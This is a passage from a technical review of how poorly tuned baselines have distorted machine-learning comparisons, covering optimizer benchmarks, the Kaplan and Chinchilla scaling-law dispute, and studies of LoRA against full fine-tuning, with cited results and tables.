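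AlgoPerf builds this into its rules. Entrants either submit a search space with their algorithm and get a limited number of tuning trials, or enter a self-tuning class, which suits optimizers that set their own learning rate. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses a competition run under both sets of rules. Comparing the optimizers without any tuning would not have been fair. For each of four optimizers, Dahl and colleagues looked for the setting that came closest to suiting all eight tasks. On at least one task, that setting was still at least 16.9% worse than the best setting they had found for that task.

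A search can also fail because it leaves out a necessary setting. In another of their experiments, Nesterov momentum beat AdamW on a CIFAR-10 network, with an error of 3.8% against 4.1%. After a small change to one block of the network, Nesterov momentum's error rose to 7.3%, against 4.2% for AdamW, although both optimizers had a full sweep of learning rates. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first thousand steps brought Nesterov momentum's error back to 3.8%. Without that warm-up, Nesterov momentum would have looked unsuited to the new network.

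### Plain gradient descent on language models

Choi and colleagues also left batch size, the number of examples whose gradients the optimizer averages before each step, out of their searches. They fixed it for each task and named this as their first major caveat. The caveat matters for their transformer result, which seemed to support the common belief that plain SGD is far too slow to train language models.

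In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, at seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. At each batch size they ran a grid search for SGD without momentum, Adam, Adafactor (a memory-saving relative of Adam) and Muon (a newer optimizer that transforms the updates of a whole weight matrix together), for a total of 3,110 runs. All four optimizers did best at the smallest batch size, where their losses were similar. The gap between them grew with the batch size.

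Every run used the same amount of text, so the batch size determined the number of steps. With 512 tokens per sequence, a batch size of 1 gave about 1.2 million steps and a batch size of 4,096 gave 286. Marek and colleagues hypothesize that when there are so few steps, each has to be long. Where the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in another, a long step would overshoot the steep direction and make the weights bounce from side to side. Momentum would average out the bounces, but short steps would avoid the overshooting. They illustrate this on a toy problem with two variables. They also suspect that an earlier study found SGD far behind Adam because its smallest batch size was 64.

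Small batches had themselves received an unfair verdict. In 2024 Lechao Xiao had reported that batch sizes of 16 and 32 did worse than 128 and 256 when training with Adam. That experiment tuned the learning rate but kept β₂ at 0.95, a value at which a squared gradient loses half its influence in about 14 steps. With small batches, 14 steps cover very little text, so v becomes a noisy average. Marek and colleagues instead hold fixed the number of tokens over which the influence halves, which gives the rule

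new β₂ = (old β₂)^(new batch size / old batch size)

Under this rule, reducing the batch size from 512 to 1 raises Adam's β2 from 0.95 to 0.9999. When Xiao's experiment was repeated with the rule and no further tuning, the small batches did as well as the large ones.

The evidence for SGD is weaker on larger models. SGD at batch size 1 finished slightly behind AdamW at batch size 512 on a model with 124 million parameters, where every optimizer had a tuned learning rate. It matched AdamW at 1.3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, but this result should count for less, because AdamW ran at the settings published for GPT-3 while SGD got the best of four learning rates. Tuning had improved AdamW on the smaller model and would probably have improved it here too. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that tuning only the learning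 rate in the GPT-3 recipe could make a model of 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Marek and colleagues corrected a false negative for SGD, but they may have introduced a smaller one for AdamW by not tuning it on the larger model.

Batch sizes of 1 and 2 also cut the useful work done per second by roughly 30 to 70%, so a run takes about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. For practical training, Marek and colleagues instead recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy, which on a large cluster can still mean many millions of tokens. At that scale, the old verdict that SGD is worse than Adam may well be right. The finding is more useful to someone with one device and little memory, because SGD stores only the weights and gradients, while Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight.

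### Constant weight decay under Muon

Papers on newer optimizers have often underrated AdamW, their baseline, and claimed that the new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

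Muon was among the fastest optimizers, and new variants of it are now compared with the original. One variant replaces constant weight decay with scaled weight decay. Under constant decay, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the current learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Scaled decay also reduces λ in proportion as the learning rate falls, so the pull on the weights fades faster towards the end of training. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested how much of the reported benefit of scaled decay remains after careful tuning. The usual comparison underrates the baseline, constant decay.

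Results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. At one shared setting, constant decay was worse by 0.035, which made scaled decay appear to save a third of the computing. Xin then tuned the learning rate and its product with λ together for each method, because weight decay acts through that product. Constant decay was now worse by only 0.0026 (95% interval 0.0018 to 0.0034), and the saving in computing fell to about 3%.

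In the shared setting, the product of learning rate and weight decay was 5.4 times too high for constant decay and 3.8 times too high for scaled decay. Scaled decay applies only 73% as much decay over a whole run, so it partly corrected the excess, and this accounted for most of its apparent advantage over constant decay.

Xin calls the tuned difference divided by the untuned one the "survival" of an advantage. In the full search it was 7.4%. The remaining difference is small but probably real, since scaled decay won with all four seeds. Xin repeated the comparison at two larger sizes with a simpler search, which tuned the product but not the learning rate separately:

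| Active parameters | Untuned difference | Tuned difference | Survival | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% | 4 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% | 1 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% | 1 |

The models use only some of their weights, the active parameters, for each token. Over an eightfold range of sizes, the tuned difference grows by more than 40% and survival doubles. The tuned difference is the better guide to the trend, because survival also rises when the shared setting becomes less bad for the baseline, which exaggerates the trend. Had the tuned difference stayed at 0.0036 throughout, survival would still have risen from 10% to 15%.

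Even that growth is uncertain. The increase is 0.0015, about twice the standard deviation between seeds at the smallest size, and the two larger sizes had one seed each. The best product also lay outside the range of the sweep for scaled decay at 3.9 million parameters, and for both methods at 15 million, so a wider sweep could change those results. The larger models had only the simpler search, which at the smallest size gave a difference of 0.0036, compared with 0.0026 from the full search. One author ran the study on one graphics processor, and its largest model is tiny by current standards. Xin says the data don't support extrapolating the growth further. In a different comparison, Wen and colleagues saw the advantage of Muon over AdamW shrink with size, which is a reason not to assume that a small gain will keep growing.

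Tuning at a small size and carrying the settings over to a larger one is also risky. Xin predicted the best products for the largest model from the two smaller ones, and the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using them would have raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for constant decay and 0.0020 for scaled decay. Because both losses would have risen, the measured difference would have shrunk only from 0.0051 to 0.0045. If the prediction had been wrong for only one method, the measured difference could have been off by as much as 40%.

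## More training data judged a poor use of computing: the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Researchers training a language model on a fixed computing budget must divide it between the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. Large models are usually too expensive to train twice, so researchers train many small ones, find the best division at each small budget, and extrapolate. The first widely used rule derived this way put most of any extra computing into size. It gave too little weight to training on more text, which is another use of the same budget rather than a new method or an old baseline.

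A training run takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. At a fixed C, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large stops training too early. The best size lies in between and grows approximately as C to some power a. Since N times D is proportional to C, the best amount of text grows as C to the power 1 − a.

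Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put a at 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it at about 0.50. For a hundredfold increase in computing, the two rules give:

| | Exponent a | Growth in model size | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29-fold | 3.5-fold |
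| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 10-fold | 10-fold |

The gap widens with further extrapolation. For a ten-thousandfold increase in computing, the amount of text must grow 12-fold under the first rule and 100-fold under the second.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers built accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on about half a token per parameter.

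Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. The lowest points on their training curves gave 0.50. Training a range of sizes at each of nine fixed budgets, and finding the size with the lowest loss at each, gave 0.49. For the third estimate they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

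Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other two terms are the penalties for limited size and limited text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives a = β/(α + β). If extra text reduces its penalty at the same rate as extra parameters reduce theirs, then α equals β, a is 0.5, and size and text should grow in the same proportion.

This third method gave 0.46, but the fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values and that the original paper had rounded the results too coarsely. Their own fit, to data they reconstructed from the original paper's plots, agreed with the first two methods.

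### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues worked at DeepMind, which had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They estimated that the best size for a model trained with that much computing was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same amount of computing. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

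Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla used AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, and its training kept a more precise copy of the weights. Hoffmann and colleagues tested these two changes on a model with 680 million parameters and found that the changes clearly improved the results, so the extra text can't account for all of Chinchilla's lead.

A smaller experiment compares the two rules more cleanly. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and the 2022 rule about 2.9 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and proportions. The budget allowed about 35 billion tokens for the larger model and about 60 billion for the smaller, which finished with the lower loss. Each model was trained only once, and a shared learning rate could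 have favored one of them, but the sizes differ by a factor of only 1.7, so the same rate probably suited both.

### The first explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier study's error on its learning-rate schedule. After warm-up, the learning rate usually decays towards zero over the rest of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with a decay lasting about 130 billion tokens, and measured the loss at points along the way. A model measured after 5 billion tokens was still at almost its full learning rate, so its loss was higher than it would have been under a schedule planned to end there.

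Hoffmann and colleagues showed that planning the learning-rate decay for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one noticeably worsens the result, but they didn't show that it changes the best model size. If it raised the loss of every model at a given computing budget by the same amount, the best size would stay the same. Their study also differed from the earlier one in several ways, including larger models and a fuller count of the computing, so it could show that the old rule was wrong but not which difference mattered.

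### Correcting one fault at a time

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) first reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its suspected faults one after another. The experiments comprised more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

Kaplan and colleagues directly measured an exponent of 0.88, using one batch size of about half a million tokens for most runs. They knew this batch size was wasteful for some runs, and adjusting for it with a formula lowered the exponent to the published 0.73.

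Each row below keeps the corrections above it, except that the last drops the matched decay and holds the learning rate constant after warm-up.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
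| Decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings chosen for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal result into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted a model's size and computing. Porian and colleagues calculate that this omits 94% of the computing in their smallest model but only 8% in their largest, so small models appeared to be far smaller and to use far less computing than they did. Suppose the best model size really grows tenfold when computing grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5. If the omission makes the smaller model's size and computing look a third of what they are, and barely affects the larger model, then size appears to grow thirtyfold and computing three-hundredfold, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

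The 2020 study warmed up the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for models of every size. When the last layer's computation is counted, the smallest budget in the new study can train the smallest model on about 400 million tokens, so that run would end with the learning rate at a quarter of its peak. Small models needed extra text to get past the warm-up. The best amount of text was therefore too high at small budgets and grew too slowly as budgets increased, and extrapolating that slow growth made more text look like a poor use of computing at large budgets. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

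The reproduction compared model sizes using one shared batch size, learning rate and β₂. The team tuned the small models, extrapolated the trends, and found that the shared values suited a model of roughly 200 to 350 million parameters. For the 5-million-parameter model, the batch was about 13 times too large and the learning rate about four times too low. The smaller batches also needed a higher β₂, as Marek and colleagues later found. Because the best values changed with model size, as the best weight decay did in Xin's experiments, the shared settings worsened the small models' results and skewed the whole trend.

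Matching the decay to each run, the remedy the 2022 explanation implied, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final set-up reached 0.50 without any decay, so matching was neither sufficient nor necessary to recover the Chinchilla rule. Matching also nearly doubled the computing the experiment needed, because each budget required separate runs. Decay is still useful in a real training run, since it lowered the loss substantially and helped more as budgets grew.

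The 2022 paper's explanation can be read more generously as including warm-up, which is part of a learning-rate schedule and did turn out to matter. Porian and colleagues consider this reading but think the explanation referred to decay, because the paper's supporting experiment varied only the decay.

They also kept the tuned optimizer settings but restored two faults, the long warm-up and the omission of the last layer. The exponent rose to 0.72, close to the published 0.73. This suggests that the 2020 adjustment for batch size had worked about as intended, and that those two faults account for most of the remaining error.

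### Why the error was hard to see

The faulty reproduction fit a power law as well as the corrected version did, so the fit gave no warning of the errors. In the faulty version, the power law explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size. The curve of lowest loss against computing also looked normal, because two errors almost cancelled in Porian and colleagues' experiments. The long warm-up and large batches made the loss too high, while the missing layer made the computing figure too low.

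Kaplan and colleagues had tested learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters. They concluded that the choice of schedule was mostly irrelevant as long as it included a warm-up and a final decay and the learning rates summed over the run were large enough. This finding was about long runs, since a warm-up of 3,000 steps is about 1% of their standard 250,000 steps but can be most of a run that stops early. They cautioned that short runs might tolerate a higher learning rate, which they hadn't tried, and that they might have missed an important hyperparameter.

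A reasonable objection to the correction is that Porian and colleagues tuned their optimizer settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla rule recommends, which could have favoured the answer they found. They used the records of their tuning runs to estimate how ideal settings at every ratio would have changed the exponent. It moved by less than 0.032, and away from the 2020 value. The settings also carried over to the second text collection, on which they had not been tuned. All of these models are much smaller than Chinchilla, but the three faults should matter less at larger sizes, where the last layer is a small share of the computation and a fixed warm-up is a small share of the run.

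### Parameter counting as a rival explanation

In concurrent work, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the discrepancy to how the 2020 study counted parameters. They used the loss formula fitted in 2022 to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range of the 2020 study. They then analysed the curves as the 2020 study had, leaving embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, out of the count. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones.

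They checked this by training five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and excluding embeddings gave 0.74. A constant learning rate tuned for each model also gave 0.49, so matched decay again made no difference. Using a single learning rate for all the models gave 0.58, so tuning mattered here too.

In both accounts, counting was the largest fault and decay was unimportant, but they differ on the rest. If counting alone raises the exponent from 0.50 to 0.73 or more, it leaves nothing for warm-up to explain, yet Porian and colleagues moved the exponent by 0.10 by changing only the warm-up. The simulation shows that miscounting could have produced an error of the right size, but not that it did so alone. Its result also depends on which model sizes go into the fit, because embeddings make up most of the parameters in the very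 smallest models. The account with several causes has better support because it rests on real training runs with about a thousand times as much computing.

### The Chinchilla rule since 2024

Further checks have supported the exponent of 0.5, though not every later analysis agrees with it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately altered the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data and found that the main results held despite sizeable errors. Additive or systematic errors affected the results most. Leaving a layer out of the count is an error of this kind, since it omits a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

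Two papers disagree about a newer set of training runs called Farseer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that the best model size in these runs again grows as the 0.5 power of computing. *Skaling* (2026) estimates that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as budgets rise, which implies an exponent of about 0.57. That is well below 0.73, but the difference from 0.5 matters a great deal in extrapolation. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond the data, the Chinchilla formula fitted to these runs recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the estimates in *Skaling* fall to between 20 and 40.

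Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of formula. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compared two formulas for the loss and found that their recommended model sizes agreed only over a fairly small range of budgets. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check those conclusions.

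The usual rule of thumb is still about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but that ratio minimizes loss only for a fixed amount of training computation. A smaller model needs less computation each time someone uses it, so developers often train one on far more text than the rule recommends. LLaMA-3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

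## Low-rank fine-tuning judged weaker than full fine-tuning

Most developers start with a finished language model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021 that uses fewer computing resources, trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Several comparisons have found that LoRA, the candidate, performs worse than full fine-tuning, the baseline. The gap is partly real and partly a result of how experimenters set up LoRA.

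A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it adapts and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. Training changes only A and B, which together are called an adapter. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, since BA is a sum of r simple patterns, each one column of B times one row of A. At rank 16, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The constant α scales the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the original model.

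LoRA's main attraction is that it uses less memory, because an optimizer has to store extra numbers for every weight it changes and LoRA changes far fewer. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. One server can also hold a single copy of W and many small adapters for different users. LoRA also needs less arithmetic, because it never computes the gradient of W. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning needs 3N² multiplications per token, and LoRA at rank r needs 2N² + 6Nr. When N is 4,096, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% as many at rank 256.

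### The evidence against LoRA

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on code and on maths, using either continued pretraining or instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. They then counted correct answers to programming problems and school maths problems.

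| Training data | Full fine-tuning, best score | LoRA at rank 256, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Maths, questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Rank 256 is unusually high. At the more common ranks of 16 and 64, LoRA reached only 35.8% and 41.7% on the code questions after four passes through the data, though rank 64 was nearly enough for the maths questions, at 62.4%. On a broad mixture of chat, maths and other tasks, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, and rank 16 was enough for conversation, though that test had only 80 questions. LoRA also damaged the model's other abilities less. After continued pretraining on code, the average score on three tests of common sense and general knowledge was 61.7% with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. LoRA's disadvantage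 was therefore limited to continued pretraining, at every rank tested, and to low ranks on harder instruction data.

Biderman and colleagues describe an exhaustive learning-rate sweep for each method, and they had already reported most of what later papers say about LoRA's sensitivity to the learning rate. LoRA's best rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning. No other rate in the sweep brought LoRA to at least 90% of its best score, whereas two other rates did so for full fine-tuning on code and three on maths.

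Common software scales LoRA's correction by α divided by the rank, so raising the rank without raising α weakens the correction. Biderman and colleagues also found that at rank 256, an α of 512 did much better than 32 at every learning rate they tested. They point out that earlier studies, which had concluded that rank made no difference to LoRA, had kept α fixed. That null result may well have been a false negative for high ranks.

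However, the published sweep covers only instruction tuning. For continued pretraining on code, the paper lists the same learning rate, 0.00001, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. If LoRA's best rate was several times higher there too, some of the 3.9-point gap comes from unequal tuning. The maths result is harder to explain this way. In continued pretraining on maths, LoRA's rate was four times that of full fine-tuning, close to the fivefold ratio chosen for rank 256 on the maths questions, where higher rates made training unstable. Yet the gap was 9 points, more than twice the gap for code.

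### Ten times the learning rate

Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, sweeping the learning rate separately for each condition. The researchers trained the models on an instruction-following dataset and part of a reasoning dataset. They mostly compared losses, which are less noisy than counts of correct answers but don't directly show how well a model solves problems.

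High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same training curve. Lower-rank LoRA followed that curve at first, and the lower the rank, the sooner it fell behind. In sweeps of 14 models, LoRA's best learning rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, whatever the model's width. The gap is almost the same in the invented example at the start of this report, where the better method loses because it is run at its rival's best learning rate. Someone who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA without changing the learning rate would make the same mistake.

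Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of ten. Thinking Machines tried to derive it and got the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32. The factor also seems to rise to about 15 in runs shorter than roughly 100 steps, although the evidence is anecdotal. The likely reason for the rise is that B starts at zero, and until it has grown, changes to A hardly affect the model. LoRA therefore starts with a lower effective learning rate than the nominal one.

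Rank matters much less to the best learning rate, which changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Dividing by r turns the sum of r patterns into an average, and the expected size of an average doesn't grow with the number of terms, so a sweep at one rank is a fair guide to the others. The two groups disagree about α, though. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank and could not improve on it, while Biderman and colleagues found 32 far too low at rank 256. Raising α has partly the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a wide learning-rate sweep might compensate for a low α, but Biderman and colleagues say that high learning rates made training unstable when they tried this.

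Applying LoRA to the wrong layers can also make it look weak, and no learning-rate sweep will correct this. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did so. But most of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In Thinking Machines' tests, LoRA on attention alone did significantly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers alone, and adding attention to the feed-forward layers brought no further gain. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain this, since attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 0.24 billion. Biderman and colleagues had earlier found much the same on code. An experimenter who followed the original paper's recommendation would therefore have underrated LoRA.

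### Where the deficit is real

Thinking Machines found two situations in which LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning even when every learning rate is tuned. One is when the training data contain more information than the adapter can hold. The post estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and that a text contains at most about 1 bit per token that a model would have to memorise.

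These figures fit Biderman and colleagues' results fairly well. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size to theirs, has 0.70 billion parameters and could store about 1.4 billion bits. Continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens could supply up to 20 billion bits, far more than that, while the code questions supply at most 73 million. But a rank-16 adapter could hold nearly 90 million bits, more than the code questions supply, and rank 16 still did poorly on them, so enough storage evidently doesn't guarantee efficient learning. Thinking Machines likewise says low capacity slows learning rather than limiting how low the loss can go.

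Biderman and colleagues studied the same question by examining how full fine-tuning changes the weights. They subtracted the original matrices from the fine-tuned ones and calculated the rank needed to reproduce 90% of the variation in the difference. The required rank was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank after only 0.25 billion tokens of code, and it increased with further training. They caution that a good low-rank solution might still exist, since full fine-tuning doesn't optimize for low rank.

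LoRA also performs worse than full fine-tuning with large batches. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap grew with the batch size, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines thinks this is because a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so people can often avoid the problem by using them.

Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity. In Thinking Machines' experiments, a model attempted maths problems and received one reward per attempt, which conveys about 1 bit. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training supplied around 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. LoRA at rank 1 matched full fine-tuning to within the noise. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did, the opposite of what Biderman and colleagues saw in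 instruction tuning. Thinking Machines says it wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible, so it has an interest in LoRA doing well, but its post also reports the results unfavourable to LoRA.

### The right ratio at the wrong level

Setting LoRA's learning rate to ten times that of full fine-tuning is better than using the same rate for both, but it is not enough to make a comparison fair. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a matched encoder and decoder, each with 400 million parameters, to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. The encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, while the decoder reads from left to right, as chat models do. They took the tenfold ratio from Biderman and colleagues, using learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

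At these conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points better whenever they trained the model on the label alone. They then trained the encoder at six learning rates per method, with five seeds each, and picked the best rate on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their conventional rates, so the tenfold ratio between the two rates was right.

| Model and learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA (90% interval) |
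|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, conventional | 82.57% | 84.63% | +2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Encoder, both tuned | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |
| Decoder with an added classifier, conventional | 78.0% | 80.8% | +2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) |
| Decoder writing the label, conventional | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) |

The same fourfold error hurt LoRA much more than full fine-tuning. On the validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its conventional rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. At five times the conventional rates, LoRA dropped to 68.0% and full fine-tuning to 83.2%. LoRA's scores also varied more when the rate was too high, with a standard deviation across 15 seeds of 1.99 points at the conventional rate and 0.65 at the tuned one.

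After tuning, the encoder results passed an equivalence test for whether the difference lay within a margin fixed in advance, here 2 points either way. The lower rate happened to reduce full fine-tuning's test score slightly, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because full fine-tuning scored 84.63% at its conventional rate, only 0.18 points above the tuned LoRA.

LoRA's 2.65-point deficit on the decoder that writes the label remains unexplained because Alderete and colleagues did not run the same search there. Some of it probably comes from tuning as well, since halving LoRA's learning rate in one extra test raised its score by 1.67 points. Training the decoder to write a short reason after the label raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points and closed the gap with full fine-tuning. But the baseline was LoRA at the conventional learning rate, and they acknowledge that part of the gain may come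 from under-tuning that baseline.

All six authors work for Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and the paper is a preprint that covers one task and one small model size. But they set the main analysis and the margin before the runs, which left them less room to interpret the results favourably.

### A parity that stricter testing removed

Experimenters have also overestimated LoRA and related methods. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, re-tested LoRA and three other parameter-efficient methods after a series of papers had claimed that such methods equal or beat full fine-tuning. Many of those papers had used the same data to decide when to stop training and to report the result, which can inflate a method's score by stopping at a point where it happens to do well on that data.

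To measure the benefit, Chen and colleagues split one small test set in half and always reported accuracy on the second half. Choosing the stopping point on that same half, rather than on the first, raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning by 0.3 points, LoRA by 2.6, and prefix tuning, which adds trainable inputs to each layer, by 9.4. This faulty procedure helped the less stable methods most. Chen and colleagues note that LoRA's inventors had not used it, so the criticism applies to other papers in the field.

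They then compared the methods on 12 language tasks, using separate data for early stopping and testing, 10 to 20 seeds, and a search over eight learning rates. On average, LoRA scored 7.9 points higher than full fine-tuning on the three tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples, 1.9 points lower on the five medium-sized tasks, and 0.7 points lower on the four largest.

This seems to contradict the later finding of parity. The learning rate isn't the obvious explanation, because both methods got the same search, but the choice of layers may be part of it. Chen and colleagues followed the original LoRA paper in adapting only two of the attention matrices. LoRA's deficits on medium and large tasks could therefore be partly due to this restriction, which Thinking Machines later found to be a handicap, though nobody seems to have rerun these tasks with adapters on every layer. Most of the deficit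 on medium tasks comes from two tasks on which LoRA's results varied by 7 or 8 points between seeds. On two of the other three, LoRA was level with full fine-tuning or slightly ahead.

LoRA's lead on the small tasks is no more reliable. On one task, LoRA, full fine-tuning and two other methods all scored exactly 63.46% with every seed, so they had probably learned only to give the more common answer. On another, where the model chooses between two alternatives, full fine-tuning averaged 54.7%, barely above guessing. Chen and colleagues think full fine-tuning overfits when there are few examples.

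### Plain LoRA against its successors

The reported weakness of LoRA has encouraged researchers to invent improved versions, which their papers compare with plain LoRA. For example, PiSSA reported about 10% higher accuracy on school maths problems, and DoRA reported gains of 37.2% on common-sense questions. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 papers on such methods chose their settings. Of these, 46 used a single fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank. Some papers that did tune gave only their best results, so readers can't tell whether the search range was wide enough.

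Lee and colleagues then tested plain LoRA and nine of the newer methods over a wide range of learning rates, with four values for every factor of ten. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters fine-tuned for maths, the ten methods' best scores differed by at most 0.84 points. They also compared plain LoRA with four of the newer methods on larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, and the best scores differed by at most 1.81 points at the main rank they tested.

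Their results for PiSSA show how a fixed rate could produce an apparent improvement. These are average scores on two maths tests for a model with 1 billion parameters, at a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |
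| Each at its best | 20.46% | 20.68% | +0.22 |

PiSSA looks 50% better than plain LoRA at the lowest learning rate in the table and clearly worse at the highest. When each method uses its best rate, the difference is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points for both. Changing the batch size would not have made up for a badly chosen rate. With PiSSA's rate fixed at 0.00002, the best batch size got it to only 16.1%.

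Lee and colleagues explain the different best rates by the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss in any one direction rises roughly as ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is then λx, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

x ← (1 − ηλ)x

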